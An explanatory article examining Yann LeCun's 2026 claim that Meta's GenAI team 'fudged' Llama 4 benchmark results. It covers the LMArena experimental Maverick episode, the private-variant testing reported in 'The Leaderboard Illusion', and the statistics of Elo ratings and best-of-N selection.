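# LeCun's account of how Meta's GenAI team lost Zuckerberg's confidence after Llama 4

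## Meta's AI teams and the people in the story

In an interview published in the Financial Times on 2 January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone behind the misleading test results for the company's Llama 4 models. He said Zuckerberg had sidelined all of GenAI, the organization that made the models. According to The Decoder, LeCun added that many people had left GenAI and more would leave.

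Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, Meta had two main AI organizations, each with its own head. LeCun's accusation concerns GenAI, which built products. He had founded the other, a research lab called FAIR.

### Models, weights and benchmarks

Llama is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the third generation, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns the structure of language and a great deal of knowledge by predicting the next token (on 15.6 trillion tokens, for the largest Llama 3). It behaves like an assistant only after post-training, in which engineers tune it on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. A company can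 post-train the same pre-trained model in different ways, so it can easily end up with two versions that answer quite differently.

Training adjusts a very long list of numbers called the model's weights, or parameters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their weights private, but Meta let people download its models' weights, a practice called open weights. This began partly by accident. According to Fortune (2024), Meta meant the first Llama only for researchers, but it leaked online and became popular with developers, who liked that it was free. Meta usually calls the later models open source, although it wrote their licence itself.

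A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions across the humanities, sciences and social sciences. HumanEval gives the model a short description of a program and asks for working code. In July 2023, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported an MMLU score of 68.9 for its largest model, against 86.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The gap on HumanEval was wider, at 29.9 against 67.0. A year later, the largest Llama 3 model scored 87.3 on MMLU, ahead of the GPT-4 version in Meta's table (85.1) and a little behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89.9). Meta used results like these to argue that it had caught up. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 scores are not strictly comparable, however, because the first comes from a model before tuning and the second from a model after it.

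Developers mostly run these tests on their own models, and the scores depend on choices that the final table doesn't show. Meta's researchers measured the effect of one such choice while building Llama 3. In the last phase of pre-training, they trained a small version of the model on practice problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Its score on held-out GSM8K problems rose by 24 percent. The largest model gained almost nothing from the same training. The team says it left the practice sets of common benchmarks out of that phase for the models it released, but outsiders have to take this on trust.

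Meta gives Llama away, so it can't judge the model's worth by what customers pay, as a firm that sells access can. It can count downloads, and when these passed a billion, the head of GenAI called it "a vote of confidence in open-source AI", according to AIM Research's *Yann LeCun Calls LLMs ‘Token Generators’ While Llama Hits a Billion Downloads*. But downloading a free model doesn't commit anyone to using it. Meta wanted Llama to improve its standing, especially with developers and researchers. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) reports that developers took to Llama 2 because it was cheaper and easier to customize than the stronger models from OpenAI and Google, and that Meta was struggling to recruit and keep researchers. Zuckerberg told The Verge that the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. Benchmark scores would matter with both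 groups, since they have little else to judge a model by in the first days after its release.

### FAIR and GenAI

LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013 to set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR), later renamed Fundamental AI Research. On the lab's fifth anniversary, Facebook said the lab's purpose was "to understand the nature of intelligence" and that its teams, by then in eight cities, published their work early and often. In *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Meta still presented open research as central to the lab.

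Zuckerberg announced GenAI as a product group on 27 February 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a rush across the industry. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) quotes him calling it "a new top-level product group", and Fortune (2023) reported that it would start with dozens of employees from teams across the company. His early list of projects included chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, image filters for Instagram and new ad formats. According to The Sun Daily, the group was meant to get the research team's findings into products faster. Its first launches included a set of chatbots with celebrity personas that September.

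The first Llama had come out on the Friday before that announcement, so GenAI cannot have built it. Its paper, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), lists fourteen authors and gives their affiliation only as Meta AI. In a November 2025 post on X, LeCun credited a small FAIR team in Paris with Llama 1 and GenAI with everything after it, according to a paraphrase in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta’s Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025).

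| Model | Release | Largest version | Training data | Built by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 65 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion tokens | FAIR, Paris |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | GenAI |
| Llama 3 | April and July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | GenAI |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 400 billion (a preview model had nearly 2 trillion) | over 30 trillion | GenAI |

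The evidence for the last column is strongest for Llama 2. That paper's title page reads "GenAI, Meta", and its contributors thank the GenAI executive team by name. The Llama 3 paper credits only a "Llama Team" at Meta. The attribution of Llama 3 and Llama 4 to GenAI rests mainly on LeCun's post, but it is consistent with the head of GenAI speaking for Llama in public, and nothing contradicts it.

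The handover was also less complete than the table suggests. Six of the fourteen people who wrote the first Llama paper, including Hugo Touvron, also wrote the Llama 2 paper, and its acknowledgments credit four others from the original team with getting the work started. So some of the people who began Llama in research continued it under the product group's name.

In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced a change that Kahn and others reported as a merger of FAIR and GenAI. Zuckerberg described it more mildly as bringing the two "closer together", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*. The clearest practical effect was on reporting lines. FAIR continued to exist, and when Meta next reorganized its AI staff more than a year later, Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) still described FAIR as separate from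 the new structure, apart from one multimedia team that moved into it.

### Who reported to whom in April 2025

Zuckerberg was at the top, and under him Chris Cox, the chief product officer, had charge of both AI organizations.

Ahmad Al-Dahle had run GenAI from the start. He joined Meta in April 2020 after 16 years at Apple. He reported directly to Cox and was probably the person below Cox most accountable for Llama 4.

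LeCun had also reported to Cox since the January 2024 change, and before that to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. He was the company's most famous scientist. Smith (2025) recounts in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* that he developed convolutional neural networks in the late 1980s, a design that let computers read handwritten digits and later changed computer vision, and that he shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He had less authority than his title suggests. He stepped down as FAIR's director in 2018, according to Fortune (2025), and Joelle Pineau was running the lab while Llama 4 was in preparation. She announced her departure just before the release. LeCun had no managerial authority over GenAI, and he publicly doubted its work, arguing that large language models would never reach human-level reasoning and planning. He says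 in The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role* that his only part in Llama was a "very indirect" role in the first version and a push to release the second one openly.

So the head of GenAI and the man who later described its fall were colleagues on neighbouring branches, and their lines met at Cox.

Alexandr Wang was still chief executive of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI systems. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired Wang, then 28, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun reported to him from then on. A later memo, described in Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, put Al-Dahle under Wang as well.

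### The Llama 4 release

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025, amid high expectations. The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025) cites a report that Meta had delayed the launch several times because the models fell short of its own benchmark targets.

Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), covered three models. Developers could download two, Scout and Maverick, that day, while Meta only previewed the third, Behemoth. All three could take in images as well as text and used a mixture of experts, a design new to Llama. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but each token goes to one shared expert and one of 128 others, so the model uses only 17 billion parameters at a time. The whole model has to sit in memory,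 but running it takes far less computation than its size suggests.

Scout was the small model, with 109 billion parameters in total and the same 17 billion active. In compressed form it fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Meta called it the world's best multimodal model in its class and said it beat Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, both from Google, and Mistral 3.1 across a broad range of benchmarks. Meta's most striking claim was that Scout could take into account 10 million tokens of text at once, a limit known as the context window, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3. But Meta had trained Scout on stretches of 256,000 tokens and relied on it to generalize to longer ones. As evidence, Meta cited tests in which Scout retrieved planted facts from long texts and predicted tokens across 10 million tokens of code.

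Maverick was the model meant for everyday use in Meta's products. According to Meta's announcement, it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on widely reported benchmarks, and matched the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. Meta also reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers and models receive ratings like those of chess players. Meta attributed that score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Most of the later dispute over the scores goes back to Meta's use of this version, which was not the one developers could download.

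Behemoth was much larger, with nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Maverick learned partly by imitating Behemoth's predictions, a technique called distillation. Meta said Behemoth was still training but already outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Nobody outside Meta could run the model to check the claim.

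*The Llama 4 Herd*, a set of technical notes that appeared in January 2026, gives the same sizes for Scout and Maverick and still lists Behemoth only as a preview. There has been no Llama 5. Meta's *Llama 4* page for developers presents these models as the latest in the Llama line, and its menu lists newer models under the name Muse.

### Timeline

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta (The Sun Daily, *Yann LeCun to leave Meta, launch AI startup*, 2025). This was seven months after the release of Llama 4 and six weeks before the interview.

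- 27 February 2023: Zuckerberg announces the GenAI group under Al-Dahle, three days after the first Llama.
- 18 January 2024: Zuckerberg brings FAIR and GenAI closer together, and LeCun moves under Cox.
- 5 April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Maverick and previews Behemoth.
- 27 May 2025: Cox splits GenAI into an AI products team and AGI Foundations, which takes over Llama.
- June 2025: Meta invests in Scale AI and hires Wang to run Meta Superintelligence Labs.
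- August 2025: Meta dissolves AGI Foundations and divides its AI staff into four teams.
- 19 November 2025: LeCun says he will leave at the end of the year to found a startup.
- 2 January 2026: The Financial Times publishes LeCun's account of GenAI's fall.

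## What LeCun said and how he could know it

Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times interviewed LeCun over lunch, and her article, "LeCun: 'Intelligence really is about learning'", came out two days after the date he had set for leaving Meta. Much of it is about his life and ideas, and the passage on Llama 4 is short. Because the article is an edited profile, readers get LeCun's answers in pieces, without most of the questions. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) discussed the article for a story about his student reading, and one of the blog's readers pointed out that Ars Technica had reprinted the whole text.

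### Six claims

LeCun made six claims in that passage. Some could be true and others false, so it helps to consider each one separately. The quotations below follow The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

| Claim | LeCun's words | How he could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks | "Results were fudged a little bit" (the detail about models is a paraphrase) | From colleagues, or from the press in April 2025 |
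| Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in the people involved | "really upset and basically lost confidence" | From Zuckerberg or other executives |
| This was the reason for what he did next | "And so" | Only from someone who knew Zuckerberg's reasons |
| He sidelined all of GenAI | "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" | From reorganizations that Meta's AI staff could see |
| Many people had left | "A lot of people have left" | From watching colleagues go |
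| More would leave | "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave" | A forecast, perhaps from what staff told him |

LeCun did not explain in any of these remarks how he had learned what he was describing. This matters most for the benchmark claim, because the story had come out within days of the release, when LMArena disclosed that Meta had submitted a special version of Maverick. His statement is new evidence from inside the company if GenAI engineers told him what they had done, but it adds very little if he was repeating what had been reported publicly nine months earlier. His account goes further than those reports in one respect. Outsiders had caught Meta using a special version on one leaderboard, while he implies that it used different models across several tests. But that implication rests on a plural noun in a journalist's paraphrase, so it is risky to rely on it much.

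He also named nobody. "Results were fudged" leaves open who did it, who approved it and whether Al-Dahle knew.

LeCun's claim about cause rests on the words "And so". Zuckerberg could have been furious about Llama 4 in April and still have reorganized his AI staff for other reasons, such as the strength of his competitors or the chance to hire Wang. To rule that out, LeCun would have needed to hear Zuckerberg's reasons from him or from someone he had told.

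### What "this" means

LeCun said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone "involved in this". He may have meant the fudged scores or the whole failed release. The order of The Decoder's account favours the scores, because the remark comes straight after them. But paraphrase separates the two quotations, and only Heikkilä and LeCun know what he said just before he brought up Zuckerberg's reaction.

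Reporters filled the gap differently. *Results Were Fudged*, a summary circulated on the technology forum Slashdot, ends the sentence with "in the release". *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, apparently a copy of Business Insider's story, gives both readings: Zuckerberg grew frustrated with Llama's slow progress, and the benchmark episode soured him on his existing AI team. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, cites Business Insider for the same two reasons.

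If LeCun meant the benchmark testing, only a few people would have been involved: those who decided which version of a model to send to which test, and whoever signed off on it. Sidelining an entire product organization for that seems out of proportion, unless Zuckerberg held its leaders responsible and saw no way to deal with them separately. If LeCun meant the release, most of GenAI was involved, and Zuckerberg reacted much as any chief executive might when an important product does badly. The scale of the response therefore fits the broad reading better, although the order of the text fits the narrow one. Zuckerberg may never have separated the two himself, since he learned of the weak model and the embarrassing story about its scores in about the same week.

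### Speed, and "safe and proved" ideas

LeCun also attributed Llama 4's weakness to pressure from Zuckerberg on GenAI to develop and release models faster, and to a breakdown in communication between the product teams and the researchers. The researchers had "a lot of new ideas and really cool stuff" that GenAI should have used, he said, but its people "were just going for things that were essentially safe and proved". He concluded, "When you do this, you fall behind" (Inc. article reposted by Climateerinvest, 2026).

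This fits the rest of his account. A team under pressure takes few risks, its model falls behind, it makes the scores look better than they should, and Zuckerberg loses patience. LeCun didn't describe that sequence in the quoted remarks, though, and it spreads the blame more widely than his line about Zuckerberg's anger does. If the pressure to hurry came from Zuckerberg, he was punishing GenAI partly for the results of his own demands.

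The complaint is hard to check because LeCun gives no example in the quoted remarks of an idea that GenAI turned down. Llama 4 wasn't an especially conservative design by Meta's standards, since its mixture-of-experts architecture and very long context window were both departures from Llama 3. But competitors had already shown that mixtures of experts work, so "proved" may be fair. LeCun is also an interested party, because he founded the research lab and was complaining that the product people had ignored research.

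### How close he was

LeCun had access to Zuckerberg. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he told the journalist Steven Levy that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly. He and Bosworth argued hard for it until Zuckerberg agreed, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Zuckerberg and Bosworth also backed the lab's research on world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves in order to predict the results of actions. LeCun therefore took part in at least one major decision about Llama, in 2023. It is much less clear whether he still attended such meetings in April 2025, but he and Al-Dahle both reported to Cox then, so he was well placed to hear how Meta's leaders had reacted to Llama 4.

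From June 2025 LeCun belonged to the division that absorbed GenAI, so he could watch the reorganizations and see who remained.

LeCun did not have a view of the work itself. He had already described his part in the first Llama as "very indirect", and he later went further. The description of his May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), puts his technical influence on Llama at "zero". The same description appears in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. Anyone would want some distance from a model that flopped, but the less he was involved, the less he can tell us at first hand about how GenAI ran its tests.

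His six claims therefore deserve different amounts of trust. He is close to an eyewitness on the sidelining and the departures. As a senior colleague, he probably heard about Zuckerberg's mood, and he is most likely passing on what others told him about the benchmarks.

Several outlets presented the benchmark remark as an admission. The Decoder writes that he "admits" the results were misleading, and Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* says he acknowledged manipulation. People usually give an admission extra weight because it harms the speaker. This one did LeCun little harm, since he had been telling the public for weeks that Llama was not his work, and he was leaving Meta.

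### Why he left, and what he stood to gain

LeCun had decided to leave Meta well before the interview appeared. According to Smith, the Financial Times reported on 11 November 2025 that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave within months to launch a company. By the time he spoke to Heikkilä, he had several reasons to think poorly of Meta's language-model work.

LeCun called Wang, his new boss, "young" and "inexperienced", and said he had no sense of how research works or what would attract or repel a researcher. He acknowledged that Wang "learns fast". He said of the new reporting line, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

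He also thought Meta had chosen the wrong technology. He told Heikkilä that large language models were a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". He suspected that many people at the company, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop expressing this view in public, and he said staying had become "politically difficult". Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) treated this disagreement as central to what it called his outburst. It also argued that he was missing the commercial point, because every large technology company now needs good language models whether or not they lead to superintelligence.

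LeCun also had a new start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which Fortune described two weeks before the interview as planning to build systems that observe and interact with the physical world. Alex LeBrun is chief executive, and LeCun became executive chair, saying he was "too disorganized for this, and also too old" to run it day to day. The company starts from V-JEPA, a design LeCun created at Meta that learns from video and spatial data as well as text, and he expected early "baby" versions within a year. In March 2026, about ten weeks after the interview appeared, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on* that LeCun had raised $1 billion. That money backs the idea that companies like Meta are on the wrong track, and an investor who believes that Meta's language-model team fell behind and then touched up its scores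 is probably a little easier to persuade of it.

These motives affect some of the six claims more than others, and resentment of Wang, the obvious motive, explains less than it seems to. Llama 4 came out two months before Wang arrived, and the old team's loss of Zuckerberg's confidence would be a decent reason for hiring him. That would be an odd story for someone who resented Wang to invent. LeCun's contempt for the technology is a better reason for caution, since it would incline him to believe the worst of the people who built Llama. His forecast that more people would leave deserves the most doubt, because he was unhappy with the new management and had just founded a company that would need AI researchers.

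LeCun had told part of this story about six weeks earlier. In a November post on X, he credited GenAI with Llama 2, 3 and 4 and said that TBD Lab, the small group that builds Meta's most advanced models, had since replaced GenAI, according to The Decoder. The post made the main point of his later claim that GenAI was "sidelined", but didn't mention Zuckerberg's anger or the benchmarks. It shows that LeCun was consistent, but it doesn't count as a second source.

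### What he added later

When LeCun discussed his departure again in 2026, he talked mainly about what had happened to his own lab, FAIR. At VivaTech he said that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab in 2025 to bridge FAIR and the Llama organization. He said FAIR was then pulled into TBD Lab's short-term goals, there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish, and he had had enough. He insisted that he wasn't bitter and was on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

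This version doesn't quite match the January interview. If TBD Lab was meant to connect FAIR to the Llama organization, Zuckerberg presumably still saw a use for that organization, or at least for its people. That sounds milder than sidelining all of it, or than LeCun's own statement in November that TBD Lab had replaced it. Both accounts can be true if Zuckerberg first intended TBD Lab as a bridge and later made it a replacement. The word "bridge" may also be French Tech Journal's rather than LeCun's.

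Neither the account of the VivaTech talk nor the podcast's description mentions LeCun discussing the fudged results or Zuckerberg's reaction again. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn anything or offered further evidence, so the lunch with Heikkilä remains the main source for his claims about GenAI.

### Who answered

Wang responded to LeCun's personal remarks but not to his other claims. On the Core Memory podcast in May 2026, Wang described LeCun as "very outspoken" and said they had run into each other in India a few weeks after LeCun called him "inexperienced". He said LeCun had also congratulated Meta Superintelligence Labs on its Muse Spark model. Techflie's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's hostilities in general "unfortunate". Wang was running another company when Llama 4 came out, so he could confirm or deny little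 about its testing.

Bosworth came closer to the subject, though he did not reply to LeCun directly. *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'* (Gairola, 2026) reports that he told the journalist Alex Heath at Davos in January 2026 that Llama 4 was a "disappointment" that lacked a clear focus and didn't excel at anything. Coming from a serving chief technology officer, the remark is good evidence that Meta's leadership regarded the model as a failure. It lends some support to the broad reading of "this" but provides no evidence about the scores.

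Al-Dahle had attributed the gap between Meta's results and other people's to differences between cloud services in April 2025. He doesn't appear to have responded to the interview, and there is no sign of a public reply from Zuckerberg or a Meta statement addressing the six claims. Their silence is weak evidence about whether the claims are true, because Meta had little to gain from reopening an argument about a model it was already replacing.

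### What the coverage got wrong

Much of the coverage claimed more than LeCun had said, including about the benchmarks. Slashdot put a paraphrase about different models for different benchmarks in quotation marks, as if it were LeCun's own words. remio's *Yann LeCun Confirmed Meta Fudged Llama 4 Benchmarks*, a post on a software vendor's blog, added a quotation in which he condemns the practice as "completely violating the principle of fair evaluation". The other reports of the interview contain no similar quotation. The post also says that the team ran many versions of the model on every test and kept the best score on each, and it concludes that Meta had admitted cheating. LeCun described no such procedure, and he wasn't speaking for Meta.

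Words like "manipulated" also suggest more than he alleged. In the reported remarks, he accused the team of choosing models to suit the tests. He didn't make the separate, more serious charges that anyone had altered test data, invented scores or trained a model on the answers.

Windows Central wrote that Zuckerberg had put pressure on "his division", meaning LeCun's, which makes LeCun sound like the head of the Llama team. He was a colleague from another part of the company, but the mistake makes his account read as a participant's confession. Particle's *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* credits LeCun with saying that the controversy led Zuckerberg to create Meta Superintelligence Labs. That may well be true, but LeCun's quoted words don't go beyond the sidelining of GenAI.

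The most misleading change was to link the departures to Wang. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) appeared under a warning that Wang "will trigger staff exodus", and CNBC's *AI godfather says Meta’s new 29-year-old AI boss is ‘inexperienced’* (2026) combined the two subjects in its headline and opening. LeCun did say that Wang didn't know what would put a researcher off, so the link isn't absurd. But his remark about people leaving comes directly after the sidelining of GenAI, and it most naturally refers to that organization's staff. If researchers whom Wang hired in the summer of 2025 later quit, that would support the headlines but wouldn't be evidence for or against LeCun's claim.

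## What the benchmark record shows

LeCun said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit." This is the only one of his six claims that outsiders can check properly, because most of the evidence has been public since April 2025. It shows that Meta promoted Llama 4 with a leaderboard score from a version of Maverick that nobody could download. Critics also accused Meta of picking that version from a large batch because it scored well, and of training Llama 4 on test questions. The evidence for these two accusations is much weaker, but people began to confuse all three charges within days of the release.

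### How votes become a rating

LMArena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a university project. Visitors write their own prompts for two anonymous models, pick a winner or call a tie, and learn the models' names only after they vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that it is hard to get a crowd of strangers to apply the same marking scheme, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Because visitors write the questions, developers also have no fixed list of answers to train on.

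Counting each model's wins would be unfair, since a model that happens to meet weak opponents wins more often. LMArena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor one number for its strength and chooses the numbers that best explain all the recorded votes. The chance that one model beats another then depends only on d, its lead in rating points:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

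The formula gives a model an expected win rate of 50 percent with no lead, 64 percent with a 100-point lead, and 91 percent with a 400-point lead, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The absolute level of the ratings is arbitrary. LMArena sets it by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a fixed score of 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

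Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Experimental Maverick, the chat-tuned version it had sent to LMArena. The downloadable version, which Meta presented as the same model, later came 32nd. If that version's rating was 1270, a round figure for that part of the table, the experimental version led by 147 points. Under the Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(-147/400)), visitors who saw answers from both would be expected to prefer the experimental version about 70 percent of the time. Assuming a rating of 1250 instead gives 72 percent, and 1290 gives 68 percent.

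Ranks are a rougher guide than ratings. Each rating has a margin of error, and LMArena ranks a model by counting only the models that are clearly above it after allowing for those margins. Many models in the middle of the table have nearly the same rating, so a few points can move a model many places. The fall from second place to 32nd therefore sounds somewhat worse than it was, although a 70 to 30 split is still a large gap.

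### From second place to 32nd

Meta did label the score as that of an experimental version, and Al-Dahle used it in his launch post on 5 April to support his claim that Maverick offered "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio". In the fine print of its launch materials, Meta described this version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report by The Verge reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A careful reader could work out that the score belonged to a different model, but few readers of a launch post are that careful, and Meta was using the score to promote the model people could download.

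Experimental Maverick entered LMArena's rankings in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that several testers found large differences between the model on LMArena and the one on other platforms, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt. The answers on LMArena were long, chatty and full of emojis. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the public version as more concise.

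Al-Dahle responded on 7 April in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, acknowledging "mixed quality across different services". He attributed this to Meta releasing the models as soon as they were ready, and wrote that the companies hosting them would need several days to get their set-ups right. This may well explain some of the poor results elsewhere, but it can't explain the gap on LMArena, where visitors had been voting on a different model.

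In a statement on 8 April, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta's "interpretation" of its rules was not what it expected from developers. It added that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles so that people could judge for themselves, promised to test the public version, and said it would update its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. The statement is fairly mild. LMArena complained about the labelling, and the word "interpretation" suggests that the rules had left some room for one. A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* was also milder in its text than in its headline, saying that Meta appeared to have cheated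 "a little".

LMArena deserves some of the blame. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that LMArena told a reporter it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release and had given many other companies the same help. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. Yet Experimental Maverick ranked second on the public leaderboard when the public could not get it, so either the policy had a gap or LMArena didn't apply it.

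LMArena's style control setting statistically adjusts ratings for features such as length and formatting. With style control on, Experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder. If its whole advantage had come from longer and better-formatted answers, it should have fallen much further, close to the public version. So the tuning probably also gave it qualities that the adjustment doesn't cover, such as a friendlier tone, or it really was better at conversation. A pleasant conversational manner is useful in a chatbot, but Meta advertised it and then released a model without it.

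By 12 April the public version had its own entry, ranked 32nd. A recent copy of the leaderboard at Arena, LMArena's current site, ranks it 260th. Most of that fall is due to newer models released in the year and a half since. But Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, still ranks a few places higher, so LMArena's voters don't seem to have found the new model any better.

Meta used a special version of Llama 4 for one leaderboard, and its spokesperson defended the practice rather than denying it. That settles the first accusation, and "fudged a little bit" is a fair description of what Meta did.

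### The 27 private variants

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena was unfair in a broader way, because it let a few large companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their suspicion that one of their models was appearing in too few battles.

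The team had records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. But LMArena appears to remove private tests from the data it releases, so the team collected its own sample to find them. Its script ran 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. In each one it asked the two anonymous models who they were, followed with a trivial question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the ratings. The script found 64 private models that it could match to a developer. Based on their answers, 27 appeared to be from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A smaller search of LMArena's leaderboard for image tasks found another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43.

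The count of 27 variants is probably about right, but it rests on models' replies when asked who made them, which are often wrong. LMArena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another model, mostly replied that they were ChatGPT. Anyone can build on Llama, so a few of the 27 could be other companies' work. The attribution of one, unicorn-engine-7, depends on a single reply. However, LMArena disputed a long list of claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and did not dispute the count. The abstract of the paper's later conference version also keeps the number, but attributes the variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. As Singh and colleagues point out, the timing also makes Meta look worse than its rivals, because the sample covers the weeks when Meta was preparing a big release.

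A more serious gap is that "The Leaderboard Illusion" was written without access to the private scores. It shows that Meta tested 27 versions and that one of them appeared in public with a very high rating. The claim that Meta chose that version because of its rating is a natural inference, but some of the 27 may have been versions of Scout, or early attempts that nobody meant to release.

### What picking the best of 27 can do

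Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their ratings would differ a little because each rests on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues show that for evenly matched models, the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so a company that published only its highest rating would report a score about 13 points too high on average.

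The paper approximates this step as the standard deviation times the square root of 2 ln N, where N is the number of variants. For 27 variants that gives 16 points, which is a bit high because the formula is an upper limit. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, so the paper and LMArena hardly disagree about identical variants. A gain of 13 points is small, turning an even match into one of 52 to 48. It also shrinks as more votes come in, because only the early votes were lucky. Another 3,000 votes on the published model would halve the error.

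Choosing the best variant raises the score more when the variants differ in quality, as real ones do. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure the paper uses as an example. The best of 27 would then score about 42 points above the average variant. Only about 4 of those points would be luck. The other 38 would reflect a lasting preference among voters for that version. LMArena made a similar point in its reply, saying that any sizeable boost must come from a better model and that a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best one. Singh and colleagues consider all 42 points an unfair advantage, because a company that knows of no option but to enter a single model gets none of them. I think LMArena is right that the score is accurate, but its critics are right that the contest is unfair.

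The paper's larger numbers depend on how much the variants differ. In one simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same paper gives a gain of 100 points from only ten. LMArena objected to a claim of that size because the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that Meta's gain was smaller, since nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta's variants differed.

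Cohere's researchers also tested this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine in between. LMArena answered that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but it also means that noise alone can change a model's rank by several places.

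| Gap in rating | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 52% | Luck from publishing the best of 27 equal variants |
| 17 points | 52% | Cohere's two identical copies |
| 38 points | 55% | Cohere's two different versions |
| 50 points | 57% | Simulated gain from testing 20 different variants |
| 147 points | 70% | Experimental Maverick against the public version, if that was rated 1270 |

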